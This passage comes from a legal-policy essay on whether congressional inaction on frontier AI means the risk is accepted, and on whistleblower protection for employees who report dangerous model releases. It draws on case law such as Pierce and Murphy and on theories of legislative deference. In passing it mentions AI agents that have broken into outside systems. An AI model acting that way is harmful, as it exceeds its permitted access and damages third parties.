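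The administration has not treated the question as settled either. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, under its existing consumer protection powers. Officials who accepted every risk that no AI statute forbids would have little reason to take either step.

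### The November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues put them at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House by 1 December. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring cite one exit poll in which 56% called the subject a "crucial or major factor", and count more than 40 ballot measures in which voters approved restrictions on data centres.

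The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of an uncontrollable model would both have said yes. Much of the 56% may reflect concern about energy, water and land, since the Associated Press had reported before the election that about six in ten Americans wanted to limit the number of new data centres. The ballot measures were also about data centres. The results show that many voters wanted something done, but they are weaker evidence of how voters judged Congress's silence or which risks from frontier models they would tolerate.

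The election results also cannot show what the outgoing Congress believed. If voters replaced members because they disliked the lack of AI rules, that suggests the public had not accepted the risk, but legislators may still have been content with the policy. A defender of deference could even cite the election as proof that the system works, since Congress left the risk alone and voters objected by electing new members who can pass a law.

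### The bills in December 2026

At the start of December, Congress had enacted none of the frontier safety bills. Any still unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including Grassley's, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Several members of Congress intend to legislate on frontier AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in the House, and his agenda includes independent safety standards and whistleblower protections.

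Any of these bills could still fail for reasons unrelated to the danger. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, and Democrats have far fewer. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, though Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled it out.

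### Placing the events on the scale

| Event | Nearest step on the scale | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 (2024) | Majority blocked | The governor has a lawful part in making statutes |
| California between the veto and SB 53 | Postponed to learn more | The governor, not the legislature, asked for the study |
| SB 53 enacted without a release ban (2025) | Possible decision to allow | Legislators knew the governor had vetoed a ban |
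| Senate removes the moratorium, 99–1 (2025) | None | The vote was about who may regulate |
| New York removes its release ban (2026) | Possible decision to allow | Removal was part of the price of the governor's signature |
| FRONTIER Act and related House bills (2026) | Considered without reaching a vote | The FRONTIER Act was only months old |
| Kennedy, Warner and Grassley bills (September 2026) | Considered without a vote, or majority blocked | Nobody counted the supporters |

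Federal lawmakers have considered frontier AI risk, but they have not voted on whether a company may release a model it knows to be dangerous. In the federal events, members neither voted down a prohibition nor expressly granted permission.

The two laws that could be read as deliberate permission come from states where majorities in both chambers had first voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases. In each state, the governor resisted before the weaker law passed. Anyone who cites the later law as proof that legislators accept the risk has to explain why the earlier vote should be disregarded.

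California is the only case in which a roll call shows that a majority was blocked. Kennedy's and Grassley's bills both sound popular, but one objection was enough to stop each of them without a roll call. There is no more evidence that most senators supported the bills than that most were relieved when somebody objected.

### Whether years of inaction add up to a choice

A defender can reply that this sorting looks at each event too closely and misses the pattern. Members of Congress have held hearings on AI since 2023, heard from company executives, critics and former employees, and seen AI agents break into outside systems. On this view, anyone who leaves the law unchanged after all of that has chosen to do so.

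He can also point to evidence about priorities. In the last days before the recess, Senate Majority Leader John Thune scheduled votes on data centre costs and on stock trading by members of Congress, although neither bill had the 60 votes it needed. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and energy projects. The House went home early. Members choose their leaders and can replace them, and a majority of the House can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but no majority has done so for the whistleblower bill. On this reading, the lack of a roll call does not matter, because members who wanted one could have had it.

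This argument is right that Congress is responsible for its inaction. Congress controls its own calendar and rules, and by late 2026 it could not claim to be unaware of the risks. The pattern also suggests that, during this Congress, neither chamber had a majority that cared enough about frontier safety to defy its leaders and put other business aside.

The deference argument needs a stronger finding than that, because a member can think a risk unacceptable and still rank it below winning an election or staying on good terms with the Speaker. The homeowner, like the woman in Eskridge's soupmeat story, is one person. Congress is more like the 535 joint owners of a building who agree that the roof leaks but cannot agree on a contractor, and whose manager may refuse to sign the contract. Their failure to repair the roof doesn't show that they think the leak is harmless, much less that they would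 want a tenant evicted for reporting it.

The hearings and bills are also evidence against reading the silence as permission. In 2026, members of both parties introduced bills to test frontier models, to require ways of shutting them down and to suspend their release in an emergency. Each sponsor was saying that the present law is inadequate. Himebaugh's warning about dead bills applies here, because if a long list of failed bills counts as a decision to accept the risk, then the more often legislators try to restrict some conduct, the more firmly they have permitted it.

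The argument from inaction is more persuasive about the illegality requirement than about the release of dangerous models. Congress has had a whistleblower bill before it for eighteen months, and the pace of the technology does not explain the delay. If the new Congress holds hearings on protecting employees who report dangers that break no law, and votes such a bill down because most members think employees should not second-guess the law, that would be a decision about the employee's own position. As of December 2026, Congress has not decided either way, while Connecticut's legislature has decided to protect employees of large frontier developers.

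## Reasons to defer to a legislature that has not decided

Defenders of the deference argument can accept that Congress has not decided whether companies may release dangerous models, and still say that everyone else should act as if Congress had allowed it. They then need reasons that would apply even if no legislator had ever thought about the subject. Philosophers, judges and legal scholars have offered several such reasons, mostly in disputes about whether courts or legislatures should make the law.

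### A fair procedure that changes nothing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to courts striking down statutes. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) assumes a society with working democratic and judicial institutions, whose members care about rights but disagree about what those rights require and need some way to settle the disagreement. Waldron thinks elections and majority voting in a legislature give each citizen as equal a say as possible, unlike a vote among a few judges, and that the result deserves respect even from people who think it mistaken. Thomas Christiano argued similarly in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a citizen who disobeys a democratic law puts her own judgment above that of her fellow citizens, and so fails to treat them as equals.

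A defender can extend this reasoning to silence. When a legislature's procedure leaves the law unchanged, as it often does, people who wanted a change have lost under the same rules that bind everyone else. If only new statutes deserved respect, a bill's opponents would have to accept defeat when it passed, but its supporters could seek the same result in court when it failed. On this view, what legislators thought about the risk doesn't matter. Supporters of Grassley's whistleblower bill had a fair chance to get it passed and have not succeeded.

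This works well when a majority votes a bill down. It works less well when nobody votes, because Waldron's case for the legislature depends on equality, and the rules that stop bills earlier are often unequal. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May set out conditions for a fair vote between two options. One is anonymity, meaning that it makes no difference who casts which vote. Another is neutrality, meaning that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies these and two further technical conditions. Unanimous consent is not neutral, because if 99 senators ask to pass a bill this way and one objects, the request fails, and it would also fail if all 100 switched sides.

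A defender of deference can reply that senators accepted this rule and could change it. But an objection only returns the bill to the ordinary procedure, where it is still pending.

An outcome of "no change" requires people to obey the existing law, and an employee who confidentially reports test results to an agency may be complying with it. Respect for the legislative procedure gives her a reason not to sabotage the model's release, and it may give a judge a reason not to invent a remedy for her. But it gives legislators no reason to vote against protecting her, because a legislature does not have to defer to its own failure to act.

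### Reliance on the existing law

Companies plan around existing law. A developer may have spent $100 million on training a model after its lawyers found no statute that would prevent the release. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), the New York Court of Appeals made a similar point about employment. It refused to let a dismissed executive sue for wrongful discharge, partly because employers and employees might have relied on the existing rule when they formed their relationship. The court noted that a legislature could change the rule for the future only. A court that recognised the claim would ordinarily apply it to the case before it, and the employer would have to pay for a dismissal that was lawful at the time.

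Reliance gives the developer a good objection to being punished for a release it had no reason to think unlawful, but no right to avoid criticism. A restaurant that meets every hygiene rule cannot fairly complain when a former cook describes the kitchen to an inspector.

The developer has a stronger complaint about losing its freedom to dismiss people, because whistleblower protection does take that away. But a statute that covers only dismissals after a stated date removes most of the unfairness. The judges' point is therefore a reason to prefer such a statute to a court ruling, but it doesn't justify having neither.

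### Whether courts would do any better

The legal scholar Neil Komesar complained in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that reformers show how badly one institution works and then hand its job to another without checking whether it is any better. Often the same conditions make both institutions work badly. Suppose a model release earns a developer $20 million and costs ten million people $5 each, or $50 million in total. The developer will hire lobbyists, but nobody will lobby over $5. Hardly anyone will sue over $5 either, unless a lawyer can combine the claims.

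Judges also learn about a problem mainly from the two sides in front of them. In *Murphy*, the court wrote that the legislature has "infinitely greater resources and procedural means to discern the public will". A legislature can hear from everyone affected and write different standards for different kinds of job.

Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review*, lists a dozen scholars, including Epstein and Eskridge, who had argued that courts should defer less because interest groups have power over legislatures. He disagreed, partly because groups that are well organised for lobbying tend to be so for litigation too. An AI company can afford better experts than a dismissed engineer can, and it can settle the cases it expects to lose before they set precedents.

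These are strong reasons not to let juries decide which models are safe to release. In a whistleblower's lawsuit, the jury has an easier task. It decides whether she reasonably believed there was a serious danger and whether the company punished her for reporting it. Juries regularly decide what people believed and why an employer acted. Unlike the ten million people, the employee also has a loss large enough to be worth suing over.

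Komesar's method creates a further difficulty for the defender, because if judges stand back while the legislature is silent, the developer decides whether to release the model. Komesar counted the market among the institutions to compare, so a fair comparison has to include the developer, which has money at stake in the decision. Courts may be a useful check on the developer even if they are slow and poorly informed.

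### When nobody can tell why a bill failed

Judges usually cannot tell whether a legislature was silent because of ignorance, lobbying, caution or a crowded calendar. If an employee's protection for reporting depended on the cause, she would have to predict what a judge would conclude about it before deciding whether to report.

Elizabeth Garrett described a related difficulty in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (2009), her review of a later book by Elhauge. To work out what a legislature would enact on a question it has not resolved, judges would have to consider current political preferences, procedural rules, the composition of parties and committees, relations with the president, and which other bills could carry the measure. She expected that some honest judges would fail at this task and that it would let others reach almost any conclusion.

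The defender concludes that judges should treat all silence alike and presume that the legislature accepts the conduct. Treating all silence alike is sensible, but a judge can also do that by giving silence no weight, which takes no more investigation and assumes less. A statute that protected reports of serious danger would not require anyone to explain the silence either. Garrett's difficulty is a bigger problem for a critic who wants to protect employees only where lobbying blocked a vote, because he would need judges to make the finding they are worst at.

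### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In the spring of 1975, she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, which some people suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and Ortho might have been able to develop one with less saccharin in about three months. Then, apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

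Pierce believed that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and in June she resigned because she thought the company was demoting her. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of the appeal that she had lost her job because of the dispute.

The court ruled against Pierce, but it changed the law in employees' favour by holding that an employee can sue if her dismissal is contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". Judges may find such a mandate in statutes, regulations and judicial decisions, and sometimes in a professional code of ethics. The California majority later allowed a shorter list in *Gantt*. In Pierce's case, the majority thought that the oath's general promise to do no harm did not forbid this work. Ortho could not test the drug on people without permission from the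 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it had not yet requested. Pierce called saccharin controversial rather than harmful, and her lawyer did not plan to ask the jury to decide whether it was safe.

The majority therefore saw a disagreement between doctors. It wrote that chaos would follow if one doctor could decide "according to his or her individual conscience, whether a project should continue". This is a serious argument for deference, and it doesn't depend on Pierce being wrong about saccharin. Her supervisor, also a doctor, had reached the opposite conclusion, and the company could not act on both doctors' judgments.

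Justice Morris Pashman, the only dissenter among seven, agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce might meet it. He cited the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, American Medical Association guidelines, and a state statute under which doctors could lose their licences for gross malpractice. Any of these might forbid exposing patients to an unnecessary risk for profit, and he wanted Pierce to have the chance to prove it at trial. He noted that the formula contained saccharin at 44 times the concentration allowed in a twelve-ounce soft drink.

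Pashman also denied that Pierce was claiming a veto, because she had only refused to take part and Ortho had continued by assigning the work to others. He pointed out that the FDA might approve the formula without learning that a safer one could be developed. He asked whether the majority would have had her wait to object until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose.

### How far the AI example resembles Pierce

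In both cases, a technically trained employee thinks commercial pressure has overridden a safety concern, and no statute clearly forbids what the company is doing. The other facts differ considerably.

| | Pierce | The cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee did | Refused to work on the project | Reported test results confidentially to an agency |
| Evidence of danger | A scientific controversy | The company's own evaluation |
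| When she acted | Before any test on patients | After the company released the model |
| Approval the company needed | FDA permission to test on people | None |

The last row matters most because Congress had not been silent about new drugs. It had forbidden companies to test them on people without the FDA's permission, so an official would have to consider the application before any patient took the formula. The majority relied on this several times, and said that the case would be "far different" if Ortho had defied a refusal by the FDA. By deferring, the court left the question to the FDA. No American official has to approve the release of a frontier model, so a court that deferred in the same way would leave the question to the developer.

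Pashman's worry about an uninformed regulator is also stronger in the AI example because the company misstates its results, whereas he could only point out that nobody knew what the FDA would learn.

*Pierce* fits some AI disputes much better. Suppose a researcher refuses to help train a model because she thinks all frontier research is too dangerous. Her colleagues have read the same papers and disagree, and no test has found anything alarming. If she demands to keep her job while refusing its main duties, she is asking her employer to organise its work around one side of an unresolved scientific dispute, and the *Pierce* majority's objection applies in full.

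### Murphy and Labor Law 740

Some judges defer because they expect the legislature to act once it is clear that the courts will not. A New York case offers a test of that expectation. American Home Products fired Joseph Murphy, an assistant treasurer aged 59, in 1980. He said he had told its officers and directors about at least $50 million in illegal manipulation of secret pension reserves, which exaggerated the company's growth and earned senior managers undeserved bonuses. The New York Court of Appeals let him pursue a claim of age discrimination, but held that any change to the law on wrongful discharge must "await action of the Legislature".

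But the court, not the legislature, had made the rule that the court left in place, adopting at-will employment in 1895 from a treatise on the law of master and servant. Judge Bernard Meyer, who dissented in part, called this origin bizarre because none of the cases cited in the treatise supported the rule. He still agreed that the court should not create a wrongful discharge claim, partly because New York's legislature had already passed many laws against particular kinds of dismissal. He would have let Murphy sue for breach of contract, since Murphy alleged that the company's rules had required him to report what he found.

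In 1984, the year after the ruling, the legislature passed Labor Law 740, a whistleblower statute for private employees. It protected an employee only if the employer had broken a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The statute would not have helped Murphy, because false pension accounts do not endanger anyone's health. It also would not have helped an employee who reported a danger that no law addressed. In 1996 the Court of Appeals narrowed the protection further, holding in *Bordell v. General Electric* that the employee had to prove an actual violation, not just a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

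Legislators replaced this double requirement in 2021, and the change took effect in January 2022. An employee now needs a reasonable belief either that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The second option is a form of danger-based protection, which covers reports of serious danger to the public whether or not any law was broken. It might well cover the employee in the cyberattack example if she worked in New York, though she would usually have to try to raise the problem with her employer first.

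### What New York can show

New York's experience shows that a legislature can pass a statute soon after a court declines to act, but not that the court's refusal caused the statute. According to the opinions in *Murphy*, legislators had introduced whistleblower bills in 1981, 1982 and 1983. The 1982 bill failed, but its supporters had reintroduced it by early February 1983, several weeks before the ruling. That bill already combined a breach of law with a danger to the public, so the idea behind the 1984 act predated the ruling. The ruling may still have helped the act pass by ending employees' hopes of winning in court.

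The court went on deferring. Cardozo School of Law's teaching materials, *Case Sequence* (2019), follow *Murphy* with two later decisions. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), the court made an exception for a lawyer whose firm had fired him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct, as the profession's rules required. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), it refused to extend the exception to a hedge fund's compliance officer who had objected to his boss's trading. The broader statute came nine years after *Sullivan*. It may not have been a response, and if it was, it was a slow one.

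Experience in other states suggests that courts can also prompt legislation by acting. New Jersey's court created its wrongful discharge claim in *Pierce*, and six years later the state's legislature passed a broad whistleblower statute, the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. In Montana, judges weakened at-will employment so much that employers faced large and unpredictable jury awards. A 1987 statute then required good cause for most dismissals but capped the damages. The economist Alan Krueger argued in 1991 that employers generally come to support legislation once court rulings have made the old rule risky for them.

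Comparing three states cannot show which approach works better, because the states differed in many other ways. But it is enough to reject the claim that legislatures act only if courts hold back. In New York, the court left employees, the weaker side, to obtain a statute. They got one quickly, but it was narrow, and legislators took 37 years to remove the double requirement.

### Calabresi and Dixon on inertia

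Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, thought courts were too passive about old law. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), he observed that legislatures pass many statutes but seldom revise them, so a statute can survive long after losing majority support. He considered letting courts treat an outdated statute somewhat as they treat their own precedents. If the statute no longer fitted the surrounding law, a court could revise it or threaten to, and people who wanted the old rule back would have to persuade the legislature to restore it.

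Applying this to at-will employment would be less bold than Calabresi's main proposal, since judges made the at-will rule. Courts also have to rule on the cases before them, while a legislature can ignore a subject for decades. But California's illegality requirement is in a statute. A judge who removed it because she thought it had lost public support would need political knowledge that Garrett doubts judges have.

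In *The Core Case for Weak-Form Judicial Review*, Rosalind Dixon (2017) accepts much of Waldron's case but argues that it applies less strongly to "weak-form" review, in which judges may examine legislation broadly but do not have the final word. Such review can correct legislative "blind spots" and counter "burdens of inertia", which prevent a legislature from protecting a right that most people accept. In *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review*, Tushnet similarly values weak-form review as a way for courts to alert legislators to problems they overlooked.

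Dixon writes about constitutional rights, and the US Constitution does not generally stop a private company from dismissing an employee for what she says. But a common-law claim for wrongful discharge is weak in Dixon's sense, because the legislature can abolish it with an ordinary statute. A court that recognised such a claim for employees who report serious dangers would still leave the final decision to legislators.

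Burdens of inertia exist only if the public broadly supports a change. Verdugo and López (2026), in *Constitucionalismo responsivo cuesta arriba*, distinguish agreement that there is a problem, agreement that the present policy is wrong, and agreement on what should replace it. One does not imply the next. Chileans widely agreed that their pension system had serious problems, but they disagreed about how urgent these were and whether to rely on markets or solidarity. Reform did not come until 2025. Verdugo and López believe it came in spite of the courts, whose contradictory rulings on pensions had made the political conflict worse.

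On frontier AI, the public record supports the first kind of agreement and some of the second, but the bills in Congress differ too much to show the third. Even on the narrower question of whistleblower protection, a judge who relied on Dixon's theory would be guessing about every senator who has not sponsored Grassley's bill. Dixon acknowledges that a ruling could also reinforce the inertia. Legislators might feel less pressure to regulate dangerous releases if they believed employees would now reliably report them.

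### Elhauge's rule

Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, asks why courts often interpret statutes in ways that the legislature probably would not like, although judges presumably prefer not to have their decisions overturned. His answer is that an unwelcome interpretation may provoke legislators into stating what they want. In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), he gives the example of *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Supreme Court read unclear statutes in favour of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The prisoners had no political influence, so a ruling against them would probably have stood whether or not Congress agreed with it. The ruling in their favour led Congress to pass a statute on their trials within months.

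The rule applies only if it is unclear what the legislature would enact, if legislators are much more likely to correct one ruling than the other, and if the harm from having the wrong rule in the meantime is acceptable. Elhauge also holds, as Garrett notes, that a legislature's inaction generally does not reveal what it wants, so his theory does not depend on silence having a meaning.

Here is an example of the rule with invented numbers. Suppose a judge must decide whether to recognise a claim for employees who report lawful dangers. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the legislature would reject the claim if it resolved the question. Employers would have a 0.7 chance of getting a statute to reverse her if she wrongly recognised the claim, while employees would have only a 0.1 chance if she wrongly refused it.

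| Ruling | Chance that the legislature disagrees | Chance that it then fails to correct the ruling | Chance of a lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the claim | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Recognise the claim | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The judge should recognise the claim, although she thinks the legislature would probably reject it, because doing so halves the chance that an unwanted rule survives. In general, if q is the probability that the legislature would reject the claim, and d and e are the chances that employers and employees can get an unwanted ruling corrected, recognising the claim is better when

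q(1 − d) < (1 − q)(1 − e).

With q at 0.6 and e at 0.1, this is true whenever d is above 0.4.

### Developers and employees under the rule

At first sight, the rule favours AI employees. The few frontier developers have a great deal at stake, employ lobbyists and have ready access to legislators. Their employees are scattered among competing companies, and those with the most to report would take the greatest risk by campaigning openly. If a court put the burden of obtaining a statute on the developers, they could meet it. *Murphy* instead left that burden on employees.

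But the gap may be smaller than it looks. Employees have allies, including the groups that supported Grassley's bill, and a developer might not want to be seen asking for the freedom to fire people who warn of danger. Developers would not all be on the same side either, because a company that already promises not to retaliate has less reason to pay for a campaign to reverse the ruling.

Developers would also face the obstacles that hold up everyone else's bills. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study of federal lobbying, policy changed within two years on about 30% of the issues. If developers' chance of reversing an unwanted ruling were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the chance of a lasting error from recognising the claim would rise to 0.42, compared with 0.36 from refusing it, so the rule would favour the developers. A state legislature might act faster than Congress, but nobody has measured the odds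 for either side. Garrett makes the same complaint about Elhauge's illustration, in which legislatures overturn 60 to 90% of the rulings designed to provoke them. Elhauge neither offers nor claims to have evidence for that range.

She also doubts that judges need to provoke a legislature into acting. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped work on a dam to save a small fish, and Congress responded with a more flexible procedure for endangered species. Elhauge counts this as a success for his approach. But the majority and a dissenting justice had both called on Congress to act, so the request may have mattered as much as the ruling. Judges who clearly ask the legislature to act avoid imposing a rule that they think it would probably reject.

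The parties to the case also have reason to complain. If a judge recognises the claim mainly to get a reaction from the legislature, the developer pays damages under a rule that the judge may expect legislators to repeal. If the judge refuses the claim, the employee loses her job and the public may lose the warning. Elhauge's third condition takes account of such interim harms, but it is easier to correct an award of damages than to undo a cyberattack. This favours the employee's side in the AI example in a way that the probabilities alone do not show.

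The rule also applies only to unclear statutes, and Elhauge agrees that judges must follow clear ones. A judge therefore cannot use a default rule to remove the illegality requirement from California's statute. Judges have more discretion over the common-law claim in New Jersey than they do in California after *Gantt*.

When there are more than two options, Elhauge suggests that an uncertain judge should often choose the moderate one, even if it is the least likely to match what the legislature wants. In his illustration, one extreme has a 40% chance of matching, the other 35% and the middle option 25%. Suppose the first extreme is to protect only reports of illegality, the second is to protect any honest safety concern, and the middle option is to protect reports to an agency about a substantial danger. If being one step away from the legislature's preference counts as an error of 1, and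 two steps as 2, the average error is 0.95 for the first extreme, 1.05 for the second and 0.75 for the middle option.

Garrett replies that people dispute what counts as moderate. They would here too, since a developer could say that the middle option already departs radically from at-will employment. But the calculation shows that when a judge has the power to choose and is honestly unsure what legislators want, leaving the employee unprotected is not necessarily the most deferential option.

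## Whether protecting a disclosure overrides the legislature

According to premise 3 of the deference argument, protecting an employee who reports lawful conduct overrides the legislature's acceptance of that conduct. Premise 3 could be false even if a legislature had passed a statute permitting the release of dangerous models, because a law that protects a report does not restrict the conduct that the employee reports.

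### Forbidding, reporting and publishing

A law against releasing the cyberattack model takes away the company's freedom to release it. An employee who reports the test results to an agency gives information in confidence to officials, who may lack the power to act on it. If she publishes the results, she gives the same information to everyone, including customers, competitors and potential attackers.

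Protecting an employee who reports a release does not forbid the release, as the notation for weak and strong permission shows. Let α be a state's statutes, p the release of the model, and r the dismissal of an employee for reporting it. A whistleblower statute adds the norm Ph r, which prohibits the dismissal but by itself implies nothing about p. Everything that followed from α also follows from the enlarged set of statutes, so if α implied P p, a permission to release the model, the company still has that permission. It loses only its freedom under the at-will doctrine to dismiss the employee for reporting.

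If a statute stops the company from firing the employee in the running example, the model stays on the market. Bullock and Arnold make this point about Grassley's bill, which imposes no affirmative duties on companies and does not keep them from selling their products. A public body then decides what happens next, within its officials' existing powers. The officials might enforce a law against false statements, warn hospitals, ask the legislature for more authority or do nothing.

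The authorities that receive a protected disclosure may have little power to act on it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. This is a defect for anyone who hopes a report will stop a release, but it also shows that protecting a report is far from prohibiting the release.

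Publication can have a larger effect, because customers may abandon the model before any official has considered the evidence, and nobody can take the information back. The Institute for Law & AI warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help hostile groups reproduce it. It adds that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's staff to obtain the rival's secrets. These are good reasons for a legislature to treat publication separately. But publication does not forbid anything either, and a legislature cannot easily say that people defy it by informing the voters who give it authority.

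Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. Grassley's bill does not clearly solve this problem, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and creates no trade-secret immunity. A company could argue that a report containing its secrets is not a lawful act and so is not protected by the bill.

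### The cost to the company

A defender of premise 3 can reply that liability for retaliation itself burdens lawful conduct. A company that releases the model must either keep employing someone it no longer trusts or pay damages. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites self-reported data that put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with between 44% and 57% of it in equity. Grassley's bill would award twice the back pay owed. For an engineer who lost a year's pay, that would be about $1.1 million if the court counted the equity, and between about $480,000 and $620,000 if it counted only the cash. The company would also owe interest and legal costs, and would have to give her the job back.

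The company can still release the model and avoid this liability by not retaliating. But the law may influence its decision about the release, because managers who know that any evaluator can go to an agency may delay a lawful product to avoid awkward questions. They may also hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has made a report. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

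Some of AIWI's proposed amendments would raise these costs. One amendment would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, so an employee who expected to lose his job might file a report first. Another would allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

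Some prominent opponents of AI regulation do not seem to regard whistleblower protection as a disguised ban. According to Bullock and Arnold, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53. Representative Obernolte, the main backer of the proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, joined Ted Lieu in introducing the House version of Grassley's bill. Their support does not prove that the burden is small. A heavy enough penalty could discourage releases almost as effectively as a ban, so legislators have to consider the size of the penalty as well as the principle.

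### Who would define an unacceptable risk

The defender also worries that a broad danger standard lets people with no mandate decide how much risk is acceptable. "Substantial" danger has no numerical definition. If a jury decided that a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down a hospital was substantial, other developers might treat its verdict as a safety standard, although no legislator had voted for it. An agency could also use employees' reports to press companies to withdraw products it has no power to ban.

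The jury decides only whether the employee's belief was reasonable. If she puts the chance of a successful attack at 5% and the company's experts put it at 0.1%, a jury can find both estimates reasonable. She would then keep her job, and the company could leave its model on the market.

The worry is more serious where the definitions are broad. The U.S. Congress text of Grassley's bill covers almost anyone in commerce who pays people for work, not only frontier developers, and it covers dangers from the use of AI as well as its development. A hospital could therefore face a claim from a nurse who warned that its scheduling software was leaving wards dangerously understaffed. Legislators may want that result, but if they don't, they can narrow the definitions. They can also limit what an agency does with a report while still letting the agency learn of the danger.

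Once a legislature has enacted the words "substantial and specific danger", judges and juries have a mandate to apply them, as they apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases. The objection that they lack a mandate applies only where a court creates the protection itself.

### Courts and legislatures as audiences

If a California company fires an employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law, she may ask a judge to protect her although no statute does. The company can answer that the legislature limited the general whistleblower statute to reports of illegality, and that a judge should not extend protection further. This argument concerns the judge's role and does not depend on whether the legislature accepted the danger or had even heard of it, because under *Gantt* California judges must take public policy from constitutions and statutes. The Institute for Law & AI adds that statutes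 are preferable for a practical reason, because an employee often cannot predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether a court will extend common-law protection to her.

The same argument does not work against Grassley's bill. Congress is the legislature, so by enacting protection for people who report lawful dangers, it would exercise the authority that premise 1 describes. Even if an earlier Congress had expressly permitted dangerous releases, the present one could withdraw that permission. It could also leave the permission in place and take the much smaller step of protecting people who report what the releases involve.

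The senator may still vote against the bill because of its cost, the danger to trade secrets or the likelihood of false alarms, and she can weigh these against its benefits. Congress's past silence is not a further reason to vote no, because if it were, no legislature could properly pass its first law on any subject.

California's legislators evidently saw no contradiction between allowing conduct and protecting reports about it. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, but it protects some employees who report one. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8. Legislators also limited the protection by removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions as they revised the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

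### Whether to settle the substantive rule first

An opponent of Grassley's bill might accept all this and still argue that Congress should first decide which releases to forbid. Employees could then report breaches under an ordinary illegality requirement. With a clear rule, companies would know what they may do, employees would know what they may report, and juries would not have to interpret a vague phrase.

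Alexander, who warned against making employees a substitute for regulation, shares part of this concern. In her Bloomberg Tax article, she asks whether relying on individuals to disclose risks reduces the pressure on lawmakers to regulate the technology. But she does not ask Congress to withhold whistleblower protection until it agrees on regulation.

Waiting for the substantive rule could take a long time, since the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by mid-September 2026. Lawmakers would meanwhile lose information that could help them write it. The rule also would not cover every danger. Congress has regulated railways since the nineteenth century, yet it still protects railway workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions. Regulators need insiders even where detailed rules make the wrongdoing illegal. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which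 enforces a large body of securities law, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012.

A report is of little use if nobody can respond to it. Grassley's bill lists the officials an employee may report to, but it does not set up an office to receive AI warnings or require anyone to investigate them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a hotline or a designated office for this purpose. Congress could add one without first agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release.

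### The text of three danger-based protections

Legislatures have worded whistleblower protections based on danger in several ways. Illinois, for example, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. This section compares a federal statute for government employees, California's SB 53 and Grassley's pending bill.

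| | Federal employees | SB 53 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
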